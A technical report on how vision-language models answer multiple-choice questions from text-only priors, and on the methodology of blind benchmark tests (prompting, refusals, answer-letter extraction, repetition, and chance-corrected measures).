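# Text-only priors in vision-language models: how models answer multiple-choice questions about images without using the image

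## How a model can answer a question about an image from its text

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input. Researchers often test VLMs with multiple-choice benchmarks, in which each item has an image, a question and a few answer options. The benchmark scores one option, the key, as correct and the others, the distractors, as wrong. The text of the question and options can make one option look likely even without the image. The probabilities that a model gives the options when the image is missing are its text-only prior. If the prior favours the key, the model can earn a point without using the image, even though people read the score as a measure of how well it uses images. The prior can also favour a distractor and pull the model's answer away from what the image shows.

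Roh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BUZZY*, work through an item of the second kind. It comes from MMSci, a benchmark of figures from the journal *Nature Communications*. The image compares two chemical marks on DNA, 5mC and 5hmC, in fertilised eggs. Some of the eggs grew from egg cells that lack a gene called PGC7. The question asks which caption best describes the whole figure, and there are four options:

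- A: the activity of the Tet genes during development
- B (the key): an increase of 5hmC in the maternal genome of fertilised eggs from egg cells without PGC7
- C: 5hmC appears mainly in the paternal genome of early mouse embryos
- D: 5hmC is present in the fertilised eggs of rabbits and cattle

Only the image shows that B is correct. In the row for the eggs without PGC7, the 5hmC signal is stronger in the maternal genome. The question gives almost no clue to the answer because it would fit any figure in the benchmark. The options reveal the general subject, and C is especially attractive because it describes a real and well-known pattern in embryos. Without the image, the VLM gave C a probability of 0.91 and B a probability of 0.04. With the image, it shifted toward B but still answered C, with probabilities of 0.24 for B and 0.72 for C.

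### From image and text to a letter

In a common design, an image encoder converts the picture into a series of vectors, and a small component called the projector maps these into the form that the language model uses for pieces of text. The resulting image tokens join the text tokens of the question and options in one sequence, which the language model processes as a whole. (Not every VLM works this way. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision keeps images out of the token sequence and brings them in through separate attention layers, as Ahmed, Miah and colleagues note in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026).) For each possible next token the language model then computes a logit, a raw score. A tester who has told the model to reply with one letter can read off the logits of the letters on offer and turn them into probabilities with the softmax function:

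$$p(c) = \frac{e^{\ell(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\ell(c')}}$$

Here $\ell(c)$ is the logit for the letter of option $c$, and the sum runs over all the options. Running the same prompt with and without the image gives two distributions over the same options:

$$p_{\text{mm}}(c \mid \text{image, question, options}) \qquad p_{\text{txt}}(c \mid \text{question, options})$$

The first is the multimodal distribution and the second is the text-only prior.

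The ratio of two options' softmax probabilities is $e$ raised to the difference between their logits. In the MMSci item, the text-only ratio of C to B is 0.91 to 0.04, or about 23 to 1, so C leads by 3.1 logits. With the image, the ratio is 3 to 1, a lead of 1.1. The image therefore shifted the difference by about 2 logits toward B, the key, but a shift of more than 3 was necessary to put B ahead.

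Two cautions apply to these numbers. First, Roh and colleagues made their models output a letter at once, without written reasoning, and the letter with the highest logit may not match the answer a model would write out in words. *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a study of small language models, cites earlier work in which written answers changed less than these letter choices when the options were reordered. Second, the text-only run is a separate run on an unusual input, so Roh and colleagues treat its output as a proxy for the textual preference at work when the image is present. Nobody can measure that preference directly from the normal run.

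Why should a VLM have a strong text-only prior at all? Part of the answer is that its language model has usually learned from enormous amounts of text. Ahmed and colleagues add an argument about the training objective. Standard training minimises the average of $-\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, image})$. The lowest loss that any model can reach with the image is the conditional entropy $H(A \mid Q, V)$, the uncertainty about the answer $A$ that remains once the question $Q$ and the image $V$ are known. For a model that ignores the image the floor is $H(A \mid Q)$. The gap between the two is

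$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q),$$

the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Where questions nearly determine their answers, this gap is tiny.

In VQA, an early dataset of questions about photographs, 98% of questions that begin "Is there a clock" have the answer "yes", as Goyal, Khot and colleagues found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016). If the photograph always settles the answer, a model that ignores the photographs and always puts 98% on "yes" has an average loss only 0.14 bits per question higher than a model that reads them perfectly. If the answers were split evenly, the difference would be a full bit for a model that put 50% on each answer. Training on such lopsided questions therefore gives little reason to prefer a model that uses the images, though this does not prove that any particular VLM ignores them.

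### Four sources of a correct blind answer

Sometimes a model can answer a question from its text alone because general knowledge is enough. Goyal and colleagues asked crowd workers to find, among 24 similar photographs, one that would change the answer to a given question. The workers typically failed on questions such as "What color is the banana?", because hardly any photographs show bananas that aren't yellow. A model can answer "yellow" without the image by relying on accurate knowledge of bananas, so the question doesn't test whether it can use the image.

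The wording of the answer options can also help a model answer. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models only the answer options from three text benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model was significantly more accurate than if it had always chosen the most common answer letter. Accuracy was highest on HellaSwag, at 58.5%. People had written that benchmark's correct answers and a model had written the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have revealed which answer was correct.

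Such a cue can sit inside a single option or in the contrast between options, as when three numbers are odd and one is even. To separate the two, Balepur and colleagues asked the models to judge each option alone as true or false. On two of the benchmarks, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, so the contrasts mattered. The models could also sometimes go beyond surface cues and work out the missing question from the options. In 43 cases, LLaMA-2 inferred a question that one of the options could answer and used it to reach the correct answer. Of those questions, 42% matched the original in meaning.

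A model may also have seen the test item during training. To check for this, Balepur and colleagues kept the question but replaced all four options with copies of the correct answer, left them blank, or removed them, so that only a memory of the correct letter could help. The models beat the baseline only once, and barely. The test would miss a model that had memorised the items with their options in another order, and it covers models from 2023. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that merely naming the benchmark in the prompt raised newer models' accuracy without images. They suspect that the models had both seen leaked test items and learned patterns in the dataset. These two causes are hard to tell apart from outside, but learned patterns alone can produce high accuracy. A small text-only model that came out a year before a chest X-ray benchmark was later trained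 on the benchmark's public questions without their images, and it beat radiologists on the held-out test.

A model can also answer correctly by luck. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so one correct answer without the image is very weak evidence of anything else. Luck can also combine with knowledge and cues in the wording. A model may use background knowledge to rule out two options, detect odd phrasing in one of the remaining two, and still choose between them by chance.

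### Letter preferences and hallucination

A text-only prior depends on the content of the answer options. Models can also favour a particular letter or position in the list, regardless of which option is there. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) traces most of this selection bias to models giving certain letters more probability in advance. Position has a smaller and less regular effect.

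*PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that scored an unremarkable 84% on 50 multiple-choice questions but chose D 22 times and A and B only 8 times each. D was also the last option, so the skew could have come from a preference for the letter or for the last position. Asking each question three times, with the option texts moved among the four slots, and taking a majority vote changed four answers and raised accuracy to 92%. Because D stayed last throughout, the vote reduced the effect of both preferences without showing which one was responsible.

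A model's preference for certain answer letters affects its answer distribution both with and without the image. The text-only run has the same letters in the same order, so a high $p_{\text{txt}}$ for option D may reflect its content, its letter or its position. Averaging each option's probability over several orders of the options isolates the effect of its content.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a benchmark needs to control for option order. In *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, shuffling the options changed VLM accuracy by only 0.33% and left the ranking of models intact. But average accuracy can stay the same while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. *Bits or permutations?* therefore counts these changes separately. When every option appears equally often in every position, the spread in how often a model picks each letter equals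 the share of questions whose answer changes with the order, multiplied by the skew toward certain letters among those questions.

Hallucination differs from a text-only prior because it concerns what a model asserts. A text-only prior involves no assertion, since a model can assign a probability of 0.91 to option C and output only the letter. Asadi and colleagues use "hallucination" only for invented details within a valid frame, such as an extra object in the description of a real photograph, and "mirage" for the description of an image that the user never supplied.

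The two can still occur together. A model that lacks the image may describe a picture in which its preferred option would be correct. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that because training examples never lack an image, the model may substitute whichever images the question makes likely and answer about those. They assume this and do not observe it directly.

When a model is given the image, its output alone doesn't show whether it used the image to answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore labels a response as mirage-like by comparing it with the model's response to the same question without the image. The label is a behavioural proxy, because a model that gives the same answer both times may have ignored the image or may have used it to confirm the answer.

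### When a prior helps and when it harms

An ideal reasoner would also use a prior. Under Bayes' rule, it would multiply the odds between two options based on the text by how much better the image fits one option than the other. If a photograph of a dog is too blurred to count the legs, "four" is the sensible answer, and a model without that prior would do worse. A prior becomes a problem when it outweighs the evidence from a clear image. In the MMSci item, the text put the odds at about 23 to 1 for C. The image shifted them toward B by a factor of 7.6, which still left C ahead, though a careful reader would have found the figure close to decisive for B.

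In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested five VLMs from 2025 on pictures of familiar subjects. The models identified and counted features, such as the three stripes of the Adidas logo, with 100% accuracy on unmodified pictures. When the researchers altered the pictures, adding a fourth stripe to the logo or a third leg to a bird, counting accuracy fell to an average of 17.05% across seven kinds of subject, and to 1.01% on the birds. Memory alone would produce the perfect score on the originals, so that score is little evidence that the models can count.

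These questions had no answer options and did not name the subject. The model identified the bird from the image and drew on prior knowledge for the number of legs, so the experiment does not measure a text-only prior in the strict sense. However, writing the subject's name on the altered picture lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points, so text did contribute.

### History: priors and weak distractors, 2016 to 2018

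Researchers found this problem in earlier systems, which were small networks trained on each benchmark's own questions. Goyal and colleagues documented how much such a network could learn from VQA without using the images. "Tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" gave 87% accuracy, largely because the question writers could see the photograph and asked about things in it.

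To correct this, they paired each question, where possible, with a second, similar photograph that had a different answer. The leading system of the time, trained on the original data, fell from 60.4% accuracy on the original set to 54.2% on the balanced set. Training on the full balanced set raised its accuracy there to 59.1%.

The distractors, or wrong answer options, were a further weakness of multiple-choice tests. *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines* (Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten, 2016) trained a simple network to judge whether an image, a question and an answer belonged together. The network beat the published systems on Visual7W, a benchmark with four options per question. When trained on the answer options alone, it still scored 52.9%, more than twice the 25% expected by chance. *Being Negative but Constructively* (Chao, Hu and Sha, 2017) repeated the experiment, added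 human volunteers and looked for the cause of the high score.

| Information available | Network, Jabri and colleagues | Network, Chao and colleagues | Humans | Network, rebuilt distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 52.9 | 52.9 | – | 17.7 |
| Question and options | 58.5 | 58.2 | 36.4 | 37.8 |
| Image and options | 63.8 | 62.4 | 75.3 | 23.6 |
| All three | 67.1 | 65.7 | 88.4 | 52.0 |
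| Chance level | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 14.3 |

*Accuracy on Visual7W in percent. The last two columns come from Chao and colleagues.*

Humans who saw the question and options but no image scored 36.4%, only modestly better than chance. The network scored 58.2%, so most of its gain over chance came from regularities that people do not notice. Chao and colleagues found that answers that were correct for some questions appeared as distractors 7.2 times on average, when an even mix would give 10.7. A rule that only counted how often each answer had been correct and how often it had been a distractor reached 48.7%. The people who wrote the distractors had seen the question and the correct answer but not the image, so many distractors were things that were plainly not in the photograph.

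The rebuilt version gave each question six new distractors, all of them correct answers to other questions. Three came from similar questions about other images, so that they would fit the question, and three came from different questions about the same image, so that they would fit the image. With only the second kind, the network reached 84.1% accuracy from the question and options alone, because most of those distractors did not fit the question. With both kinds, its accuracy without the image was 37.8%, still well above the 14.3% expected from random guessing. Later benchmark makers have also removed whole questions that models can answer without the image.

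In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) kept the VQA questions unchanged but re-divided the data so that the common answers differed between training and test. For example, the most frequent answer to "What sport" questions was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. Accuracy fell sharply for every system they tried, and the strongest dropped from 61.0% to 34.4%. The test is severe because it penalizes any use of answer frequencies, even where an ambiguous photograph would make that sensible. But a system that relied mainly on the image should not have lost nearly half its score.

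Researchers made the same discovery at about the same time in natural language inference, a text-only task. A system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave a simple word-counting classifier only the hypothesis. It still labelled 67% of the SNLI dataset correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had often relied on the same patterns, such as using "nobody" or "never" to produce a contradiction.

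Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, found the same weakness in six of ten datasets. They also made a distinction that blind tests of VLMs still need, between background knowledge about the world, which may be a fair part of understanding language, and learned irregularities of a dataset, which are much harder to defend.

Using language models to write the text has not removed the wording patterns that give away answers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers trained on the hypotheses in SNLI were more accurate on hypotheses written by GPT-4 than on SNLI's own, at 88% against 72% for the stronger classifier. Current VLMs no longer need to train on a benchmark's questions to do well without its images. The four that Asadi and colleagues tested kept, on average,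 70 to 80% of their accuracy when the images were removed.

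## Running the test with the image removed

A blind test reruns a benchmark with the images removed and the questions and answer options kept. The tester then compares the blind accuracy with the full accuracy, the score on the same items with their images. Seemingly minor choices about how to run the test can change blind accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. Before seeing any scores, the tester should decide what to withhold, how to word the prompt, how to handle refusals, how to extract the answer letter from the reply, and how many times to repeat the run.

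### What to withhold

Removing only the image is the broadest version of the test. It shows when a model can answer correctly from the text alone, but not whether the model relied on general knowledge, careless wording or a memorised item. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, ran the test on six benchmarks with Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model from July 2026. They removed videos rather than still images, but the logic is the same.

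| Benchmark | Chance level | Video only | Question and options | Question, options and black video | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0 | 20.5 | 40.3 | 42.5 | 86.7 |
| EgoSchema | 20.0 | 19.6 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 80.6 |
| LVBench | 25.0 | 24.4 | 40.4 | 37.6 | 84.1 |
| QBench-Video | 37.3 | 37.7 | 49.4 | 53.5 | 74.7 |
| Perception Test | 31.6 | 29.1 | 37.8 | 37.2 | 82.6 |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8 | 12.4 | 26.7 | 26.5 | 68.2 |

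*Accuracy of Gemini 3.6 Flash in percent, from Piercy and colleagues. The chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing.*

Without the video, the model kept about half of its full accuracy on average and beat chance on every benchmark, by 6 to 28 points.

For the "video only" column, the model received the video and a request to guess a letter, without the question or the options. All six scores are close to chance, so favoring certain letters didn't help the model. Piercy and colleagues describe this condition as removing the question, and conclude that this eliminates most of the blind advantage. But the options were missing too, so the result doesn't show whether the advantage came from the question, the options or the fit between them.

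An options-only test can separate these because it withholds both the image and the question. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, ran one on 115 video benchmarks, with up to 300 questions from each. They gave Claude Opus 5 the options alone and also scored a rule that always picks the most common answer position. The better of the two beat chance significantly on 78 benchmarks, by as much as 63 points. On 17 benchmarks, it matched or beat Gemini 3.5 Flash's score with the video, or came within 5 points of it. When Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were given the question as well as the options, the better of them reached that level on another 13.

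Not all of those 30 benchmarks have badly written text. On many of the 17, even the model with the video scored near chance, so a low options-only score could match it. The comparison also sets the best text-only result against a single model's video result, and Claude Opus 5 may be the stronger model. A tester who wants to know how much the image adds should run the same model with and without it.

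If the model can answer from the options alone, either their wording reveals the correct answer or the model recognises the set of options from training. Rewriting the question won't fix either problem. If accuracy rises only when the question is added, the model is using a connection between the question and the options, which may be a shared phrase or ordinary knowledge of the subject.

A tester can also keep the image and the options and withhold the question. When Chao and colleagues tried this on Visual7W, human volunteers did well because often only one option fitted the photograph. Unlike a high blind score, a high score here may come from using the image well, but the item doesn't test whether the model can understand a question about the image.

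The last choice is whether to send no image or a blank one. A blank image keeps the image tokens in their usual place, and some evaluation software won't run without an image. Ahmed and colleagues put an all-black picture in every image slot. In Piercy and colleagues' experiment, a black video and no video gave scores within 4.1 points of each other on every benchmark. The largest difference was on QBench-Video, which asks about the visual quality of videos, so a black screen may favour options such as "underexposure" or "very poor". Testers can run both versions on a sample of items and look into any large difference.

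An unrelated image differs from no image more than a blank one does, because it contains evidence of its own and may happen to support one of the distractors. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) uses unrelated images, blank images and random noise. Replies to unrelated images are also harder to judge. Two people labelling replies for Ahmed and colleagues disagreed on 46 of 140 given after a wrong image from the same domain, but on only 13 of 140 given after a blank one.

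Whichever version the tester chooses, it is worth checking that the images have actually been removed. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, added a blind mode to VLMEvalKit, a widely used evaluation toolkit. It removes the images, leaves the text unchanged and saves the replies beside those of the normal run, so the two can be matched question by question. They checked the mode by looking for replies that mentioned the missing image and by confirming that accuracy on perception questions fell toward what the options alone would give.

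### Omitting the image silently or asking for a guess

The tester can remove the image without comment, or tell the model that it is missing and ask for a guess. Asadi and colleagues compared the two methods. In their main experiment, they removed the images and changed nothing else. For MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscopy questions, the prompt still included instructions to answer "based on the microscopy image" and to select exactly one option.

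The tests covered GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on three general benchmarks (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three medical or biological ones (VQA-RAD, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA). Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80% of their full accuracy on average across the six benchmarks. On individual benchmarks, the average across models ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

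Some of these blind scores are less impressive than they look. The VQA-RAD questions all had yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. The prompts also named the benchmark, which raises blind accuracy. A lower reasoning setting may have reduced the GPT model's blind accuracy. The model ran at high reasoning effort with images but at medium effort without them, because high effort sometimes led to endless output. There was no significant difference between the two settings on the datasets where both were compared.

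Models also differ widely from one another, which the averages don't show. Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images, because they needed those counts to filter the benchmarks. Of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 answered 456 correctly, or 44%, compared with 61.5% with images. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 correctly, or 32%, which is less than half of the 68.8% it scored with images. That result seems to conflict with their statement that every model, on every benchmark, scored more without images than it gained from having them. The differences between subjects are even larger than those between models. Across the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues tested, the image added between 1.2 and 77.3 points.

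Asadi and colleagues compared two prompts for GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, removing the image in both cases. The first was the original prompt, which didn't mention that the image was missing. The second added that the image "has been removed for this question" and asked the model to make its best guess based on its knowledge and write down its reason. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did better with the first prompt in 23 and better with the second in 5, with 2 ties.

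They attribute the difference to two modes of operation. In what they call guess mode, the model treats the image as missing and reasons cautiously from what the question openly provides. In mirage mode, it proceeds as if an image were there and internally describes one. They think this lets it use associations and hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use in guess mode.

This is possible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The two prompts differ in more than whether they mention the missing image:

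- The guessing prompt may make the model more cautious, so that it declines or hedges more often. A lower score could then come from fewer usable answers rather than worse ones.
- It asks for a written reason, which the other prompt does not.
- It tells the model to rely on its knowledge, which may steer it away from cues in the wording.
- The word "guess" may lead it to reason for less time.

There is some indirect evidence on the last point from a newer model. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks with and without the pictures and videos. The model used an average of 2,896 reasoning tokens per task with them and 1,046 without them, so removing the visual input can change the length of reasoning a great deal. A tester could check whether a request to guess shortens it further by logging the token counts under both prompts.

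If a model scored well because it assumed an image was present, it should score lower with a black video than with no video. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored about the same in both cases, which suggests that a high blind score need not depend on an imagined picture. This is weak evidence against the two-mode account, because it comes from a different model, which was not asked to guess.

A cleaner experiment would add only a sentence saying that the image is missing and leave the required answer format unchanged. It would also count refusals separately and try several wordings on several models. Until someone does this, the two modes are a hypothesis based on one model and one pair of prompts.

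To find questions that models can answer without the image, benchmark makers often use a prompt that asks the model to guess, but this can miss some of them. Removing the image without telling the model is the better default because the blind run then differs from the normal run only in the missing image. A second run with the guessing prompt is useful, particularly for a model that otherwise refuses to answer. The higher of the two scores is the relevant measure of how well the model could do from the text alone.

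Smaller changes in wording matter too. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 open-ended questions about images that did not exist and counted how often models described the image without expressing any doubt. Without extra instructions, the models did so more than 60% of the time on average. With a common evaluation instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", the rate was 90 to 100% for most models. A line saying that the message had one attachment also raised the rate sharply. Because a leftover placeholder or an attachment count can change the result, the tester should publish the exact text of the prompt.

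### Refusals

Some models decline to answer when the image is missing. For a user this is the right behaviour, but it makes blind accuracy hard to interpret, because most scoring programs count a refusal as a wrong answer.

A test on medical questions shows how misleading the result can be. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) used 175 multiple-choice items that clinicians had agreed required the image, taken from a benchmark based on the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The researchers also excluded items with cues in the text, and many of the questions were little more than "What is the diagnosis?". Random guessing would give 20% accuracy.

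| Model | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.7 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 67.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | 37.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4o | 3.4 | – |

*Accuracy on the 175 NEJM items in percent, from Gu and colleagues.*

Three of these models, and o4-mini at 33.7%, scored clearly above chance on questions that experts thought were impossible to answer without the image. With 175 questions, the standard error of a chance score is about 3 points, so luck can't plausibly explain a score of 37%. Expert judgement alone therefore can't establish that a question needs its image. The clinicians could judge what a doctor needs to know, but a model may also use how common each diagnosis is, how the options relate to one another, or a memory of the question.

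In a further experiment, Gu and colleagues replaced the distractors one by one with irrelevant options from other items. When all four were irrelevant, GPT-5's blind accuracy fell to 20.0%, exactly chance. The key was still among the options, so GPT-5 can't have been identifying it from its wording alone. The original distractors must have helped, either because their relation to the key was informative or because the familiar set of options triggered a memory of the item.

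GPT-4o's 3.4% amounts to 6 correct answers out of 175, where blind guessing would produce about 35. Ignorance alone wouldn't put a model that far below chance. GPT-4o scored so low because it often refused to answer, even though the prompt told it to reply only with the option's index and content. Its score doesn't show that the items are safe against text-only answers, since the other models' results show that they aren't. A model's behaviour on one benchmark also doesn't predict its behaviour on another. On a second medical benchmark, based on the journal *JAMA*, GPT-4o scored 68.9% without images and 69.9% with them, so it can't have refused often.

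On MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions with four options each, Degtiarev and colleagues counted the replies from which their program could not extract a letter.

| Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Ristretto-3B | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| gpt-5-nano | 10.3 | 67.5 |

*Replies without a readable letter, in percent, from Degtiarev and colleagues.*

Without images, gpt-5-nano gives a readable answer to only 32.5% of questions, so it can't score higher than that if a program counts unreadable replies as wrong. If gpt-5-nano and Ristretto-3B both guessed at random on the questions they answer, gpt-5-nano would score about 8% and Ristretto-3B almost 25%. The 17-point difference would reflect only how often each model answers.

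This can also distort conclusions about the benchmark. Degtiarev and colleagues counted the questions on which the three models together were exactly as accurate without the image as with it, then subtracted the number of such ties expected if the blind results were shuffled among the questions. The remainder was 3.2% of questions. It rose to 7.7% when they left out gpt-5-nano, but only to 3.6% or 3.7% when they left out one of the other two models.

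There are several ways of scoring the refusals. If $N$ is the number of items, $C$ the number of correct answers, $R$ the number of refusals and $k$ the number of options, the tester can report

$$\frac{C}{N}, \qquad \frac{C}{N-R} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{C + R/k}{N}.$$

The first counts refusals as wrong, so it understates how well the model can answer from the text alone. This convention is common. *EgoPass-Bench* (2026), a test of video understanding, scores unavailable responses as zero. The second leaves refusals out, which can overstate the result because models may refuse mainly when the question obviously depends on something visible, leaving only the easier items. The third treats each refusal as a random guess, which is a reasonable compromise but assumes that the model had no useful information about those items. When $R$ is small, all three give similar scores. When it is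 as large as gpt-5-nano's, no formula can recover the missing answers, and the tester should report the refusal rate beside the score.

With open models, researchers can avoid refusals altogether by reading the logits of the answer letters, as Roh and colleagues did. But if the model was about to write "I cannot see an image", the letters share only a small part of the total probability, and their ranking may be uninformative. Recording the letters' combined probability before normalising would reveal such cases.

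### Extracting the letter

A model that answers without the image may not reply with a bare letter. It may write "(B)", "The answer is B" or a paragraph of reasoning that mentions three options. Benchmark scoring programs differ in which replies they accept, and this can change scores greatly. On the QBench-Video blind run, the benchmark's official program gave Gemini 3.6 Flash 17.3%. Piercy and colleagues scored the same replies with a more tolerant program and obtained 50.8%. The scores differed because 562 of the 868 replies put the letter in parentheses, which the official program does not accept. The 17.3% score should have raised suspicion because it is well below chance, which is 37.3% on this benchmark.

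In their own procedure, a program first checks whether the reply is already a valid label. If not, it passes the reply to a language model, which must return one of the valid labels or "none". Anything else counts as wrong. The language model isn't given the answer key, since a model that had it might read the correct answer into an ambiguous reply.

Degtiarev and colleagues used fixed rules instead. Their program accepts a letter on its own, a letter followed by punctuation at the start of the reply, or a letter after the word "answer" or "option". It counts every other reply as an abstention. The rules need to be this strict because a program that accepted any capital letter at the start would record "A microscope image is needed to answer this" as option A.

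These rules and a language-model judge, applied to identical replies, agreed on every item for InternVL3-8B and Ristretto-3B. They disagreed 229 times for gpt-5-nano, which often wrote in prose. The rules, which take less compute than the judge, are therefore fine for models that keep to the format. A tester can find out which models do by running both methods on a sample.

An earlier version of their software mistakenly recorded the correct letter as the model's answer whenever the judge had marked a reply as correct. One of their checks looks for possible faulty keys by finding questions on which every model that gave a readable answer chose the same wrong option. The check found 12 such questions with the mistake and 134 without it. The program should store what the model wrote and leave the answer empty if there is no readable letter.

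Refusals and formatting failures also need separate labels, because they require different fixes. Asadi and colleagues used GPT-5 to identify replies that mentioned the missing image, and *Detect Before You Leap* gives GPT-4o mini almost the same instructions. Both judges also count any sign of uncertainty, so they group models that detected the missing image with models that only hedged. If a prompt demands an answer without explanation, as one in *Detect Before You Leap* does, the model has no room to mention the missing image, so a reply that doesn't mention it is weak evidence that the model failed to detect the problem.

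*CrossPanel* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific figures, reports both accuracy and the share of replies from which its program couldn't extract a choice. GLM-4.6V-Flash's accuracy fell sharply under some prompts, but many of the replies had no extractable choice, so worse understanding of the figures can't be assumed to explain the whole drop.

### Repeating the run

Models usually generate text with some randomness, so two blind runs give slightly different scores. Piercy and colleagues ran each benchmark blind five times. The standard deviation ranged from 0.16 points on Video-MME v2, which has 3,200 questions, to 1.20 points on Perception Test, the smallest benchmark, which has 454. For an overall score, this variation is much smaller than the effects of prompts, refusals and scoring programs, so a few runs are enough.

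One correct answer without the image is weak evidence that an item can be solved from its text alone, because lucky guesses are common. With four options, three independent guesses would all be correct only once in 64 times. When Guo and colleagues removed the pictures and videos from their 522 tasks, GPT-6 Astra still solved 6.6% on average, or about 34 tasks. It solved only 4 tasks in all three attempts, and the successes were concentrated in questions with two possible answers.

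Detecting a preference for a letter or position requires reordering the options between runs, because the preference will be the same each time an identical prompt is repeated. On 247 questions in *CrossPanel*, Qwen3.5-35B scored between 66.8 and 67.6% in four different orders, but on 82 of the questions, about a third, it did not choose the same option every time. Gu and colleagues also reordered the options of their 175 items. GPT-5's blind accuracy fell from 37.7 to 32.0% and o3's from 37.7 to 31.4%. Falls of this size on 175 items could be partly chance, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell as well. All three models remained above the 20% expected from guessing.

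A sensible minimum is to run each item with its answer options in several orders, use the same orders with and without the image, and save every reply. The tester can then report an average for the benchmark and list the items the model answers correctly in every order.

### Which models the evidence covers

The evidence on prompts comes from GPT-5.1, and the NEJM results come from GPT-5 and other models from 2025 or earlier. The most recent blind scores on multiple-choice tests in this report come from mid-2026 models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and are for questions about videos.

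GPT-6 Astra is the only model from late 2026 with a blind score, and its test used free-form answers rather than multiple choice. On the tasks of Guo and colleagues, its score fell from 53.6% to 6.6% without the visual input, and from 55.6% to 2.4% on the tasks with still images. This doesn't mean that newer models have stopped exploiting text, because the tasks had no options to compare and human reviewers had rejected about 85% of the original candidate tasks, largely for being ambiguous or testing only simple perception. The same model might still do well without images on MicroVQA or MMMU-Pro.

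## Reading a blind score: chance, ratios and noise

A blind accuracy of 38% is well above chance if every question has ten options and well below it if every question has two. For a model that scores 40% with the images, it means the images add only 2 points, compared with 42 points for a model that scores 80%. Researchers compare blind accuracy with the chance level, with full accuracy or with both. They have not settled on one formula, and the choice can change which of two benchmarks seems to depend more on its images.

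### Four measures

Let $B$ be the blind accuracy, $F$ the full accuracy and $c$ the chance level. If item $i$ has $k_i$ options, then over $N$ items

$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k_i}.$$

A free-form question adds zero to the sum, because a random guess is almost never right. Calculating $c$ from the actual items is worthwhile because the number of options can vary. Questions in QBench-Video have between two and four options, which puts chance at 37.3%. A tester who assumed four options throughout would calculate that Gemini 3.6 Flash's blind score of 49.4% is 24.4 points above chance, when it is actually 12.1 points above.

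Four measures are in use:

- Blind minus chance, $B - c$, is the number of points that the text earns beyond guessing. Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, call it the Blind Gap.
- Full minus blind, $F - B$, is the number of points that the image adds. Korkut and colleagues call it Visual Gain.
- Blind divided by full, $B/F$, is the "mirage score" of Asadi and colleagues. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *DISSECT*, use the same ratio under the name Language Prior Gap.
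- The chance-corrected share, $(B - c)/(F - c)$, is the part of the model's advantage over guessing that survives without the image. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, call it blind retention.

The two differences split full accuracy into three parts:

$$F = c + (B - c) + (F - B).$$

The full score $F$ is the sum of the $c$ expected from guessing, the $B - c$ added by the text, and the $F - B$ added by the image. If either the text or the image alone would be enough to answer a question, this split counts that question as a gain from the text.

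The corrected share follows from a simple model of guessing. Suppose that without the image a model knows the answers to a share $s$ of the items and guesses on the rest. Then $B = s + (1 - s)c$, so $s = (B - c)/(1 - c)$. Likewise, the share it knows with the image is $(F - c)/(1 - c)$. Dividing the first share by the second cancels $1 - c$ and leaves the corrected share. Real models also have partial knowledge, which this derivation leaves out. A model that can always rule out two of four options, and then guesses, scores 50% without knowing any of the answers, but the formula gives $s = 1/3$.

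Writing $\rho$ for the corrected share, the uncorrected ratio is

$$\frac{B}{F} = \rho + (1 - \rho)\frac{c}{F}.$$

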